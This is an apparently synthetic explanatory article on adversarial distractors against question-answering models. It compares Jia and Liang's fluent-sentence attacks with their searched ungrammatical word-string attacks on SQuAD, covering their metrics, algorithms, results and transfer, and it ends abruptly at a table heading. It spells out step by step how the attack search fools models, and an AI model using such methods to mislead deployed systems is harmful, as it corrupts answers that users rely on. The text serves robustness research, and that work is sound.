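# Ungrammatical word sequences and fluent text as attacks on language models: which does more damage, and why

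## Adversarial text, reading comprehension and how damage is measured

Adversarial text is written or altered to make a language model, or another program that processes language, make a mistake it would not otherwise make. Some researchers study it for security, since spammers want to get past filters. Others use it to test understanding, because a system that reaches right answers by a shortcut will often fail when the input changes slightly. One way to attack an input is to leave its words unchanged and add either an ordinary sentence or a string of words that does not form a sentence.

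A Wikipedia paragraph about Nikola Tesla says that he had cholera and that his father, who had originally wanted him to enter the priesthood, promised to send him to the best engineering school if he recovered. Suppose a model has to answer the question "What did Tesla's father originally want him to do?" An attacker could add "Edison's father originally wanted him to join the navy" to the end of the paragraph, a sentence made up for this example. Or the attacker could add "Our our father our want father to us entering of ordained", which *TASA* (2022), a paper on deceiving question-answering models, reports that an attack program produced for this paragraph. Neither addition has any bearing on what Tesla's father wanted, and a human reader would still answer "enter the priesthood". *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) compared the two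 kinds of addition and found that the jumbles did far more damage than the sentences.

A *distractor* is added text that leaves the correct answer unchanged but may draw a model away from it. A *concatenative attack* adds text before or after the input, while an *in-place edit* replaces words of the original, usually with near-synonyms. An *ungrammatical word sequence*, such as the jumble about "our father", is a string of real words that form no sentence and convey no claim to a human reader. A *fluent perturbation* is added or edited text that a reader would accept as ordinary language.

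### SQuAD and the F1 score

Much of the early evidence comes from one dataset, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The workers highlighted each answer in the text, so every answer is a *span*, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. They were told to write the questions in their own words, and the interface blocked copying and pasting, because a program can find the answer by matching words when a question repeats the paragraph's wording.

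The precaution only partly worked. A logistic regression model, a simple classifier over hand-made features, scored 51% on the dataset, but it picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time and mostly struggled to find the exact span within that sentence. Its score also fell as the grammar of the question differed more from that of the answering sentence, which did not happen with people. Jia and Liang cite an argument by Weissenborn and colleagues that many SQuAD questions can be answered with simple heuristics, which look for keywords and for an answer of the right type. This may help explain why a distractor full of question words works.

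SQuAD has two scores. Exact match gives credit only for an answer identical to a reference answer. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Prague" and the model's answer is "in Prague". One of the model's two words is right, so precision is 0.5. The model's answer contains the whole reference answer, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is 0. The scoring script ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", takes the best match when there are several reference answers, and averages over all questions. F1 ignores word order, so "Prague in" would also get 0.67.

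An average F1 of 31% includes partial credit, so it isn't the percentage of questions the model got right. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured 86.8% F1 and 77.0% exact match for human answers, and found that most mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". But an answer that a model takes from a distractor usually shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero.

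### Three models

The 2017 experiments focused on two model designs that are tiny by present standards. One of them, Match-LSTM, was introduced by Wang and Jiang (2016) in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*. It is a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and updates a running state as it goes. At each word of the passage, it computes how well that word matches each word of the question, and a final layer predicts where the answer starts and ends.

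*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, which computes a similarity score for every pair of passage word and question word. It uses those scores to find the question words most relevant to each passage word and the passage words most similar to at least one question word. BiDAF has about 2.6 million parameters, the numbers set during training. Both designs come as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines several separately trained copies (12 for BiDAF), making four test systems.

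In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described a later and much larger model, with versions of 110 million and 340 million parameters. They first trained the network on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and having it predict them from the context on both sides. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained the whole network further on a particular task. Their best system reached 93.2% F1 on SQuAD, above the human score of 91.2% that Jia and Liang had reported a year earlier.

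These models all assign every word of the paragraph a probability of starting the answer and a probability of ending it. Any words that an attacker adds become candidate answers. Because each set of probabilities sums to one, any probability assigned to the added words reduces the total left for the original words.

### What counts as a fair attack

Write *p* for the paragraph, *q* for the question, *a* for the correct answer, *f* for the model, and *v* for the F1 score of the model's answer. Jia and Liang define standard accuracy as the average over a test set *D*:

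Acc(*f*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *v*((*p*, *q*, *a*), *f*)

An adversary *A* is a function that takes an example, and optionally the model, and returns an altered example. Adversarial accuracy is the same average over the altered examples:

Adv(*f*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *v*(*A*(*p*, *q*, *a*, *f*), *f*)

The damage is the difference between a model's standard accuracy and its adversarial accuracy. The adversary takes the model *f* as an input, so the attacker may try many candidate texts against each model and choose a different one for each. Text chosen this way is *searched text*. Two models with the same adversarial accuracy may therefore have faced quite different inputs.

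Papers on classifiers often report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of correctly classified inputs on which the attack finds a change that fools the model. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack flips 45 of those 90, the success rate is 50% and the accuracy after the attack is 45%. A better attack raises the success rate and lowers the accuracy.

These numbers mean little unless the attacker is limited, because an unrestricted attacker could reduce adversarial accuracy to zero by deleting the answer from the paragraph. Jia and Liang set two conditions. The altered example must be *valid*, meaning that a human would still judge the given answer correct, and it must be "close" to the original, which they define rather loosely. For in-place edits, researchers usually measure closeness by counting the changed words. A concatenative attack leaves the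 original intact and adds a short piece of text.

A concatenative attack is valid if the added text doesn't contradict the answer. The sentence about Edison's father is valid, but it wouldn't be if it were about Tesla's father. An ungrammatical word sequence is almost automatically valid because it makes no claim, and when Jia and Liang checked 100 of their successful word strings by hand, they found none that contradicted the answer.

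Keeping the correct label is much harder when an attack edits the text in place. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 adults a mix of original reviews and reviews altered by nine published word-replacement attacks, and asked them to label each one positive or negative. Participants labelled 88.78% of the originals correctly but only 71.86% of the altered texts, all of which had fooled a model. For TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms, the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from the originals. For BAE and CLARE it was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Those two attacks choose replacements with a masked language model like BERT. Their figure is probably low because a word can fit its context but reverse the meaning ("a dull film" reads as smoothly as "a great film"). A model that changes its label on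 such a text has arguably made no mistake, so the reported success rates of in-place attacks include some cases that should not count.

Translation needs a different rule because its output is also a text. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), Michel, Li and colleagues proposed that an attack should preserve the input's meaning while destroying the output's.

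### Oversensitivity and overstability

The idea of an adversarial example came from computer vision and changed when it was applied to text. In computer vision, an attacker adds noise to an image that is too slight for a person to notice. The picture still shows the same thing, but the classifier labels it differently. This is *oversensitivity*, where a model's output changes although the meaning of the input has not.

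Any change of a word in a text is visible, and one word can alter what a sentence claims. The nearest equivalent to invisible pixel noise in an image would be a perfect paraphrase, which was hard to generate automatically in 2017. Jia and Liang therefore tested whether models notice changes that do alter the meaning. They compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The sentences look alike but are about different people in different years. A model may still treat either one as an answer to a question about where Tesla moved in 1880. Jia and Liang call this *overstability*, the failure to change the answer, or to tell two texts apart, when the meaning has changed.

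Synonym swaps test for oversensitivity, and sentences like the one about Tadakatsu test for overstability. Ungrammatical word sequences are harder to classify. They add no meaning to the paragraph, so a changed answer looks like oversensitivity. But the model has also failed to distinguish a list of question words from a statement that answers the question, which looks like overstability. The label depends on whether one compares the paragraph before and after the attack, or the added string with a real answer.

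### What the attacker can see

How much damage an attack does also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Attackers with the most access can use gradients, which indicate how the model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. This normally requires the model's internal parameters. With less access, an attacker might see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, and with even less, only the final answer. Some attacks require no access and add the same text whichever model is being attacked.

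An attacker can search much more effectively with access to the model's probabilities than with its answers alone. Suppose that swapping one word in a distractor lowers the probability of "Prague" from 0.9 to 0.8. The final answer is still "Prague", so only an attacker who sees the probabilities knows to keep the swap. Jia and Liang's ungrammatical attack used probabilities and could run to thousands of queries per question, whereas their sentence attack needed only the answers to a handful of queries. Any comparison of the two attacks has to account for these differences in access and number of queries.

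Attacks that use more queries tend to succeed more often, but the gain can be small for the number of extra queries. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared two search methods against BERT on movie reviews, with the same rules for allowed word swaps. A greedy search, which keeps the best swap at each step, succeeded on 91.1% of reviews with about 77 queries each. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines altered texts and selects the best, succeeded on 95.0% with more than 3,200 queries each.

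### Grammatical, fluent, meaningful, unsuspicious

Papers often call an attack "natural" without saying which property they mean. Morris and colleagues distinguish some of the possibilities by altering a line from Shakespeare. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" breaks a rule of grammar but keeps the meaning. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" is grammatical but changes the meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps both the grammar and the meaning, but a reader who found it in a sonnet would suspect tampering. A text can also be grammatical and mean almost nothing, as when TextFooler changed a film reviewer's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Fluency requires more than correct grammar, since a reader has to accept the text as ordinary language, but a fluent sentence can still be false or irrelevant.

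The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, the degree to which a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of *N* words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(word *i* | the words before it))

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Nonsense usually has high perplexity, but so can a good sentence that contains a rare name, such as Tadakatsu. The value also depends on which language model computes it.

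Grammar checkers work mainly from explicit rules. Morris and colleagues ran one called LanguageTool on texts from two synonym-swapping attacks and counted more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the other attack's. Many were errors that people almost never make, such as "can't compares". The Tesla paragraph shows how far an attack that aims at fluency can miss: TextFooler's version has the father "in a tiempo of angst, pledging to transmits him to the advisable engineers schooling". (The model still gave the right answer.)

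Researchers check automatic measures against human ratings, and the two do not always agree. Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler that rejected any change in which the grammar checker LanguageTool found a new error. Judges shown a mix of real and altered reviews still classified 58.8% of them correctly, compared with 69.2% for ordinary TextFooler. Guessing would give 50%. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants identified 60.3% of altered texts as computer-altered, but that figure excludes the original texts, so it is not comparable with an accuracy over both. Their participants also knew that they were looking for replaced words, and readers without that warning might well notice less.

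Whether a text keeps its meaning is even harder to score automatically. Many attacks accept a replacement word if its vector, the list of numbers that represents it, is similar enough to the original word's. TextFooler requires a similarity of at least 0.5, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether the altered text kept its meaning, TextFooler's outputs averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". To bring the ratings to around 4, they had to raise the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and also raise a similar threshold for whole sentences. They also warn against asking people how "similar" two texts are, since a reader may call two sentences similar when they differ by one word and mean different things.

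For translation, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that chrF, a score based on shared runs of characters, tracks human judgements of meaning better than the more common BLEU and METEOR. Morris and colleagues prefer sentence encoders, which turn each sentence into a vector, to any measure that counts overlapping fragments.

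## The 2017 comparison: distracting sentences against ungrammatical word sequences

Jia and Liang presented their comparison in September 2017 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Their four attack programs add text to the end of a SQuAD paragraph and change nothing else. AddSent and AddOneSent add a grammatical sentence, while AddAny and AddCommon add a string of ten words without regard to grammar.

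Jia and Liang admit that putting the text at the end was somewhat arbitrary. Text at the beginning would sit where readers expect a topic sentence. Text in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, which could change what the original paragraph means.

### AddSent and AddOneSent

AddSent changes some words of the question and turns the result into a statement that looks like an answer but is about something else. Jia and Liang illustrate this with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

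The program first alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words from similar contexts lie close together. "Domestic" becomes "foreign", "ABC" becomes "NBC", and the question becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" This step keeps the attack valid, because a statement about NBC's foreign business can't contradict a fact about ABC's domestic business.

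The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang set up 26 types, such as people's names and abbreviations, and wrote one fake answer for each. If the correct answer is a person, the fake answer is always "Jeff Dean". The correct answer to the ABC question was a proper noun that the tagging software had not recognised as any particular kind of name, so the fake answer was "Central Park".

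About 50 handwritten rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. One rule turns questions made up of "what" or "which", a noun phrase and a verb phrase into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". Here it produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

The rules don't cover everything, and the parser makes mistakes, so some of the raw sentences are not good English. For a question about which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the program produced "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881". In the last step, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each correct the sentence independently. Three more workers remove any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. That leaves at most five sentences per question, which can be very similar. The slides from Jia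 and Liang's talk list three for the Tesla question: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", "Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881" and "In 1881, Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago".

AddSent tries each approved sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent picks an approved sentence at random, so it needs no access to the model.

Sometimes neither program adds anything to a paragraph, because the first step finds no word to change or the workers approve no sentence. The model's answer to the unaltered paragraph then counts towards its score under attack, which makes the attack look weaker than it was on the questions whose paragraphs it changed.

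### AddAny and AddCommon

AddAny has no templates and no crowdworkers. It searches for a damaging string of ten words separately for every question and every model, in these steps:

1. Draw ten words at random from the 1,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English texts.
2. Visit the ten positions in random order. At each position, assemble a list of candidates from 20 newly drawn common words and all the words of the question.
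3. Try each candidate in that position while the other nine words stay fixed. Add the resulting string to the paragraph, read off the model's probabilities for all possible answers, and keep the candidate that gives the lowest expected F1.
4. Stop as soon as the model's most probable answer has an F1 of zero.
5. Otherwise make up to six passes over the ten positions. If three passes have not succeeded, draw four more random strings and search from all the starting points in parallel.

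Expected F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives them. For a paragraph *p*, an added string *s*, a question *q* and a correct answer *a*, it is

E[F1] = Σ P(*y* | *p* + *s*, *q*) × F1(*y*, *a*)

where the sum runs over every possible answer *y*. Suppose the correct answer is "Prague", and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "Prague", 0.2 to "Gospić for Prague" (F1 0.5) and 0.1 to a word in the added string (F1 0). Expected F1 is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8. If a new candidate word moves another 0.1 of probability from "Prague" to the added string, expected F1 falls to 0.7, and the search keeps that word although the model's answer is still "Prague".

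Jia and Liang trace one such search on the Tesla question, against the BiDAF ensemble. The random starting string was "heavy industry art countries applied design theory even medical process". The program replaced "theory" with "city", then "applied" with "what", and eventually produced "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move". Eight of those ten words come from the question. The model wrongly answered "medical", which is one of the other two.

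The procedure allows the string to be grammatical or to state a false answer, but the search does not favor sentences, and in practice it produced gibberish full of question words.

AddCommon runs the same search but takes its candidates only from a list of common words, without adding the question's words. On the Tesla question it found "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", and the BiDAF ensemble answered "york hotel". The string still contains "move", which is both in the question and on the common-word list. The slides give the AddCommon strings for five questions, and four of them share at least one word with the question, such as "type", "did" or "after". AddCommon therefore excludes only the question's rarer words, such as "Tesla", which identify its topic.

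### Results on the four main models

Jia and Liang ran all four attacks on the single and ensemble versions of Match-LSTM and BiDAF, using 1,000 questions drawn at random from SQuAD's development set. They used a sample because the searches in AddAny and AddCommon are slow. The scores are average F1, in percent:

| Attack | Match-LSTM single | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF single | BiDAF ensemble | Average |
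|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 43.4 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

(The average for AddOneSent is calculated from the row. The other averages are Jia and Liang's own, although the four unattacked scores as printed come to 75.6.)

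AddAny did by far the most damage to every model. The BiDAF ensemble had the best score without an attack and the worst under AddAny. Its score of 2.7% under AddAny means the search lowered F1 to zero, or close to it, on nearly every question.

AddAny and AddCommon differ only in their candidate words, but AddAny lowered F1 by 39 points more. AddCommon, which doesn't draw on the question's words, searched at length for a damaging string and still did slightly less harm on average than AddOneSent, which adds a single grammatical sentence chosen without querying the model. Bad grammar alone therefore can't explain AddAny's result.

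AddCommon did at least as much damage as AddOneSent on the single models but less on the ensembles, by 9 points for Match-LSTM and 6 for BiDAF. A string that exploits a quirk of one copy in an ensemble may have little effect on the other copies. Against AddSent, the Match-LSTM ensemble scored only 2 points higher than the single model, and the BiDAF ensemble scored no higher, which suggests that a sentence resembling the question misleads all the copies.

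AddSent's 31.3% also includes the questions to which it added nothing, and the released data allow a rough estimate of how many. *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'*, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, lists 1,787 examples for AddOneSent. The experiment had only 1,000 questions, and AddOneSent adds at most one sentence to each, so the file probably contains the 1,000 originals and 787 altered copies. If so, 213 questions, or about 21%, were not attacked. The card lists 3,560 examples for AddSent, so by the same reasoning AddSent had about three approved sentences to choose from for each question it could attack.

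If the models scored their usual 75.7% on those 213 questions, the unattacked questions supplied about 16 of AddSent's 31.3 points. Average F1 on the questions it did attack would then be about 19%:

(31.3 − 0.213 × 75.7) / 0.787 ≈ 19.3

On this estimate, AddAny did about 13 points more damage than AddSent on questions both could attack, not 25. The figure is approximate because the unattacked questions may have been easier or harder than the rest. But part of AddAny's advantage in the table probably comes simply from being able to attack any question.

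### Sixteen models and five later ones

Jia and Liang had developed their attacks on Match-LSTM and BiDAF, so the attacks might have exploited peculiarities of those designs. To check, they ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve other published models they had not used during development. Across all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4% under AddSent. The sixteen published scores under AddOneSent average 46.6%.

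A higher score on ordinary questions gave little protection. Dynamic Chunk Reader scored lower than the BiDAF ensemble without an attack (69.3% against 80.0%) but higher under AddSent (37.8% against 34.2%). The two versions of Mnemonic Reader scored highest under AddSent, at 46.2% and 46.6%. Jia and Liang suggest that the model's layer for comparing distant parts of the paragraph helps it collect all the evidence for the correct answer, which makes it more confident in that answer than in the fake one. The logistic regression baseline scored lowest both under AddSent, at 23.2%, and without an attack, at 50.4%.

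They did not run AddAny on the twelve extra models, because some of them do not output the probabilities that the search needs. The result for ungrammatical strings therefore comes from two model designs, both of which they had used while building the attack. The two figures in the paper's abstract, 36% for sentences and 7% for ungrammatical strings, also come from different sets of models as a result. On the same four models, the figures are 31% and 7%.

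Jia (2020), in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, his doctoral thesis, reports the two sentence attacks on five models that came out after the original paper:

| Model | No attack | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, single | 84.4 | 56.5 | 46.6 |
| FusionNet, ensemble | 85.9 | 60.7 | 51.4 |
| r-net+, ensemble | 87.4 | 63.4 | 52.8 |
| SLQA, ensemble | 87.9 | 64.2 | 54.8 |
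| BERT, ensemble | 91.5 | 70.7 | 61.1 |

These five models rank in the same order in every column, so among them, the ones that read ordinary paragraphs better also resisted attack better. BERT still lost 30 points to AddSent, about as many as SLQA and fewer than SAN. The thesis has AddAny scores only for the original four models, so it doesn't show whether BERT would have resisted word strings better than they did.

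### Human readers

Jia and Liang tested whether the distractors also mislead people, since one that does would reveal little about models. They showed the original and altered paragraphs to crowdworkers, three for each version, who copied the answer out of the text. They scored the majority answer, or a randomly chosen one if all three differed. Human F1 was 92.6% on the original paragraphs, 89.2% under AddOneSent and 79.5% under AddSent.

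Most of the 13-point human drop under AddSent is probably an effect of the scoring. AddSent counts the worst answer over up to five versions of a paragraph, and people sometimes make mistakes whatever the paragraph contains. Suppose a panel of three workers gets 5% of questions wrong for reasons unrelated to the added text. With three versions of each question and a separate panel for each, at least one panel would be wrong on about 14% of questions (1 − 0.95³). This doesn't affect the models, because they give the same answer every time they see the same text.

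People's wrong answers support this explanation. When people answered correctly at first but wrongly under attack, they took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases. AddOneSent shows one version per question and avoids the inflation, so its 3.4-point drop better measures how much the sentences distract people. The four main models lost 32 points under the same attack.

Jia and Liang never tested AddAny on people because, they said, the search makes too many queries for human subjects. That rules out searching for strings that mislead a particular reader, but they could have shown people the strings already found against BiDAF. Instead they relied on their manual check of 100 strings, which had found no contradictions. Few readers seem likely to answer "medical" when asked for a city, so the assumption that people ignore these strings is probably safe. Still, the attack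 with the largest effect on models has no measured human score for comparison.

The authors also read 100 of the sentences AddSent had used to mislead the BiDAF ensemble. One contradicted the correct answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had small grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters". Nearly all of AddSent's sentences are therefore grammatical, but many are too absurd to pass for part of a Wikipedia article.

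### Where the models went wrong

Jia and Liang examined how AddSent affected questions that a model had answered exactly right before the attack. In 96.6% of the failures, the model's new answer came from the added sentence.

Of 100 distracting sentences that misled the BiDAF ensemble, 75 differed from a real answer in a name, 33 contained an antonym of a word in the question, and 17 had a changed number or date. Some had more than one change. Some changes were obvious. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption". It names the wrong country and describes no method, but the model answered "corruption".

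BiDAF also gave some incoherent answers because it chooses the start and end of an answer independently. If the added sentence affects only the choice of end, the answer begins in the original text and runs on into the distractor. In 5.0% of the single model's failures and 1.6% of the ensemble's, the answer was more than 29 words long, longer than any correct answer in the development set. Match-LSTM chooses its answers in a similar way, but a fixed rule in its code blocks very long ones.

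The questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under AddSent differed from its failures in two ways. More of them shared a run of four consecutive words with the original paragraph (41.5%, compared with 21.0% of the failures), and more of them were eight words or shorter (32.7%, compared with 11.8%). AddSent always changes at least one word, and in a short question that may be the only word that ties the distractor to the topic. A distractor made from a long question keeps many of the question's words, as in the ABC example, where it keeps "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution".

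These are correlations, but both fit a model that looks for the sentence with the most words in common with the question. Such a model answers correctly when the original sentence matches the question better than the distractor does. If so, many of the successes under AddSent also come from word matching and are not evidence that the model noticed the change from ABC to NBC.

Jia traces part of the problem to the dataset. Every SQuAD question has an answer in its paragraph, so a model can choose the span that seems most related to the question without checking whether the text supports that answer. If a paragraph mentions only one year, a question that asks for a year is easy. This shortcut stops working when AddSent adds a second plausible candidate. Jia and his colleagues later built SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the paragraph does not answer. AddSent's first step produces questions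 of this kind, since a paragraph about ABC is unlikely to say which NBC division handles foreign distribution. Models trained on the new questions soon handled them well, and Jia writes that he and his colleagues should have made them more diverse.

There is no comparable count of errors for the ungrammatical strings, only the examples in the talk. In one, the question is "The number of new Huguenot colonists declined after what year?" and the correct answer is 1700. A grammatical distractor, "The number of old Acadian colonists declined after the year of 1675", led the BiDAF ensemble to answer "1675". The string "expected yet later be basis need young only required 1961" led it to answer "1961", although the string shares no words with the question. The model also answered a "where" question with "near policy" and the earlier question about a city with "york hotel". Jia and Liang chose these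 examples for a talk, so they may not be typical. But they suggest that a string can mislead the model by containing something that looks like the right type of answer, even when nothing around it matches the question.

One AddCommon example doesn't fit that description. A paragraph lists the rules on who may sit in the Scottish Parliament, and the question asks which act sets the terms for judging a person's sanity. The correct answer, the Mental Health (Care and Treatment) (Scotland) Act 2003, comes at the very end of the paragraph. After the program added "english our programs industry religion size ran maybe leave poor", the BiDAF ensemble answered "British Nationality Act 1981", which appears in an earlier sentence of the original text. That answer still gets an F1 score of about 0.17 because both answers contain "Act". An added string can therefore also do damage without supplying the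 wrong answer. BiDAF reads a paragraph in both directions, so the ten words may have altered its representation of the words just before them enough for an act from earlier in the paragraph to score higher.

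## Why the ungrammatical sequences did more damage

Besides ignoring grammar, AddAny differs from AddSent in several ways. It tries far more texts, it uses the model's probabilities, it can use every word of the question, and nobody edits or rejects its output. Any of these differences could explain why the four main models scored 25 F1 points lower under AddAny than under AddSent. Jia and Liang ran enough variants to separate some of the causes, and later experiments help with others.

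### The number of tries

At each of its ten positions, AddAny tries 20 common words and every word of the question. For a question with ten distinct words, that makes 30 candidates per position and 300 queries per pass. The first three passes work on one string and the last three on five strings in parallel, so the maximum number of queries is

(3 × 1 × 300) + (3 × 5 × 300) = 900 + 4,500 = 5,400

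Many searches succeed and stop much earlier. AddSent makes at most five queries, and a little over three on average for the questions it can attack.

Each AddAny query also gives more information than an AddSent query, because it returns the model's probabilities and not just its answer. Jia and Liang note that AddAny's search would be harder without the probabilities.

Choosing among even three sentences does much more damage than using just one. AddOneSent uses one randomly chosen sentence and leaves an average F1 of 43.4%, while AddSent picks the most damaging of about three and leaves 31.3%. Excluding the 213 questions that neither program could alter, the estimates are about 35% and 19%. The sentences for a question are often rewordings of one statement, so AddSent has little variety to work with. Fluent sentences would probably do more damage still if AddSent had thousands to choose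 from.

Those estimates are based on the assumption that AddSent altered 787 of the 1,000 questions. Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021), in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*, give the same count, and they scored the altered questions separately. Their single BiDAF model had an F1 of 21.4% on those questions, close to the 23% estimated by the method above for Jia and Liang's single BiDAF model. AddSent could have altered the other 213 questions too. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) adapted it to multiple-choice exam questions and inserted "not" in the 28.9% of questions where the program found no word to replace.

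### The question's own words

The 39-point gap between AddCommon and AddAny is only a rough estimate of what the question's words contribute. AddCommon has 20 candidates per position instead of 30, so it makes at most 3,600 queries. Its strings also contain some of the question's more common words, such as "move", which narrows the gap. AddAny also searches for which question words to use and where to put them, so ten question words in random order might do much less damage.

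Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment with more evenly matched candidate lists. Their models read a summary of a film's plot and chose one of five answers to a question about it. One model was recurrent, and the other was convolutional, which means that it looks for patterns in short runs of words. The attack started from ten common words and made two passes over them, on 200 questions. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over nine copies of each model:

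| Added string | Convolutional | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 81.1 |
| Ten common words, no search | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| Search over 20 common words | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| Search over 10 common words and the question's words | 57.4 | 68.1 |
| The same, plus the words of the wrong answers | 13.6 | 23.2 |

For a ten-word question, the third and fourth rows both use 20 candidates per position. The question's words lowered accuracy by a further 16 points for one model and 12 for the other, so a longer candidate list can't explain the drop. Adding the words of the wrong answers did even more damage, bringing the convolutional model below the 20% expected from guessing.

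Common words alone did much less damage here than on SQuAD, where AddCommon lowered the models' scores by about 30 points. The shorter search may be one reason, and the form of the answer may be another. A SQuAD model takes its answer from the paragraph, so any added word can become a wrong answer. When a model chooses among five given answers, the added string causes an error only if it makes one of the other four look better, which "york hotel" is unlikely to do.

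The question's words also affect whether a fluent sentence succeeds. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examined 100 AddSent examples using attribution, a measure of how much each word of the question contributed to the model's answer. Sentences failed to change the answer when they lacked a high-attribution content word from the question, and succeeded when the word AddSent had changed had little or no attribution. One sentence that had failed changed the answer once it kept the word "Australia" from the question.

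AddSent has to change at least one of the question's words to avoid contradicting the paragraph. For the Tesla question, it replaced both "Tesla" and "1880". AddAny can use both, because a jumble of words can't contradict the paragraph. The lack of grammar therefore helps the attacker even if it doesn't itself affect the model.

### The same texts on other models

Jia and Liang also took the texts that each attack had chosen against one model and tested them on the other three. Each row below is for texts chosen against one model, and the columns show the F1 of every model on those texts:

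| Target | Attack | Match-LSTM single | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF single | BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM single | AddSent | 27.3 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Match-LSTM single | AddAny | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble | AddSent | 31.6 | 29.4 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble | AddAny | 44.9 | 11.7 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| BiDAF single | AddSent | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
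| BiDAF single | AddAny | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
| BiDAF ensemble | AddSent | 32.7 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| BiDAF ensemble | AddAny | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |

On models other than the target, the order reverses, and AddSent's sentences do more damage than AddAny's strings. AddSent leaves an average F1 of 36.1%, and AddAny leaves 51.0% (averages of the twelve cells for each attack). Even AddOneSent, which adds a single random sentence, does more damage than AddAny, leaving 43.4%. These averages understate the sentences' advantage, because AddSent's figure includes the questions it could not alter.

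AddAny lowers F1 by about 69 points on the model it searches against but only about 25 on the others, so nearly two thirds of its damage depends on fitting the string to a particular model. AddSent lowers F1 by 44 points on its target and 40 on the others.

The main exception is the 25.0 in the last row. Strings built against the BiDAF ensemble did more damage to the single BiDAF model than AddSent did when it attacked that model directly (34.3). When strings built against the single model were used on the ensemble, the figure was 46.4. A string that misleads the ensemble has to work on the combined output of twelve copies, so it can't depend much on a quirk of one of them. The transfers between BiDAF and Match-LSTM fit this explanation. In all four comparisons, strings built against an ensemble did 6 to 10 points more damage than strings built against the single version of the same design.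 For AddSent the difference was less than a point.

Ungrammatical strings can transfer well in other settings too. When Blohm and colleagues included the words of the wrong answers, strings built against the convolutional model reduced the recurrent model's accuracy to 22.1%, slightly lower than the 23.2% from strings built against the recurrent model itself. Strings built against the recurrent model reduced the convolutional model's accuracy to 21.5%. The two models differ only in the layer that combines the word comparisons, which probably helped the strings transfer. The wrong answers' words also give both models the same false match.

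### The missing experiments

The table below groups Jia and Liang's results by the form of the added text and how the attack chose it. Each figure is the average F1 across the four main models, and a dash means they report no result for that combination.

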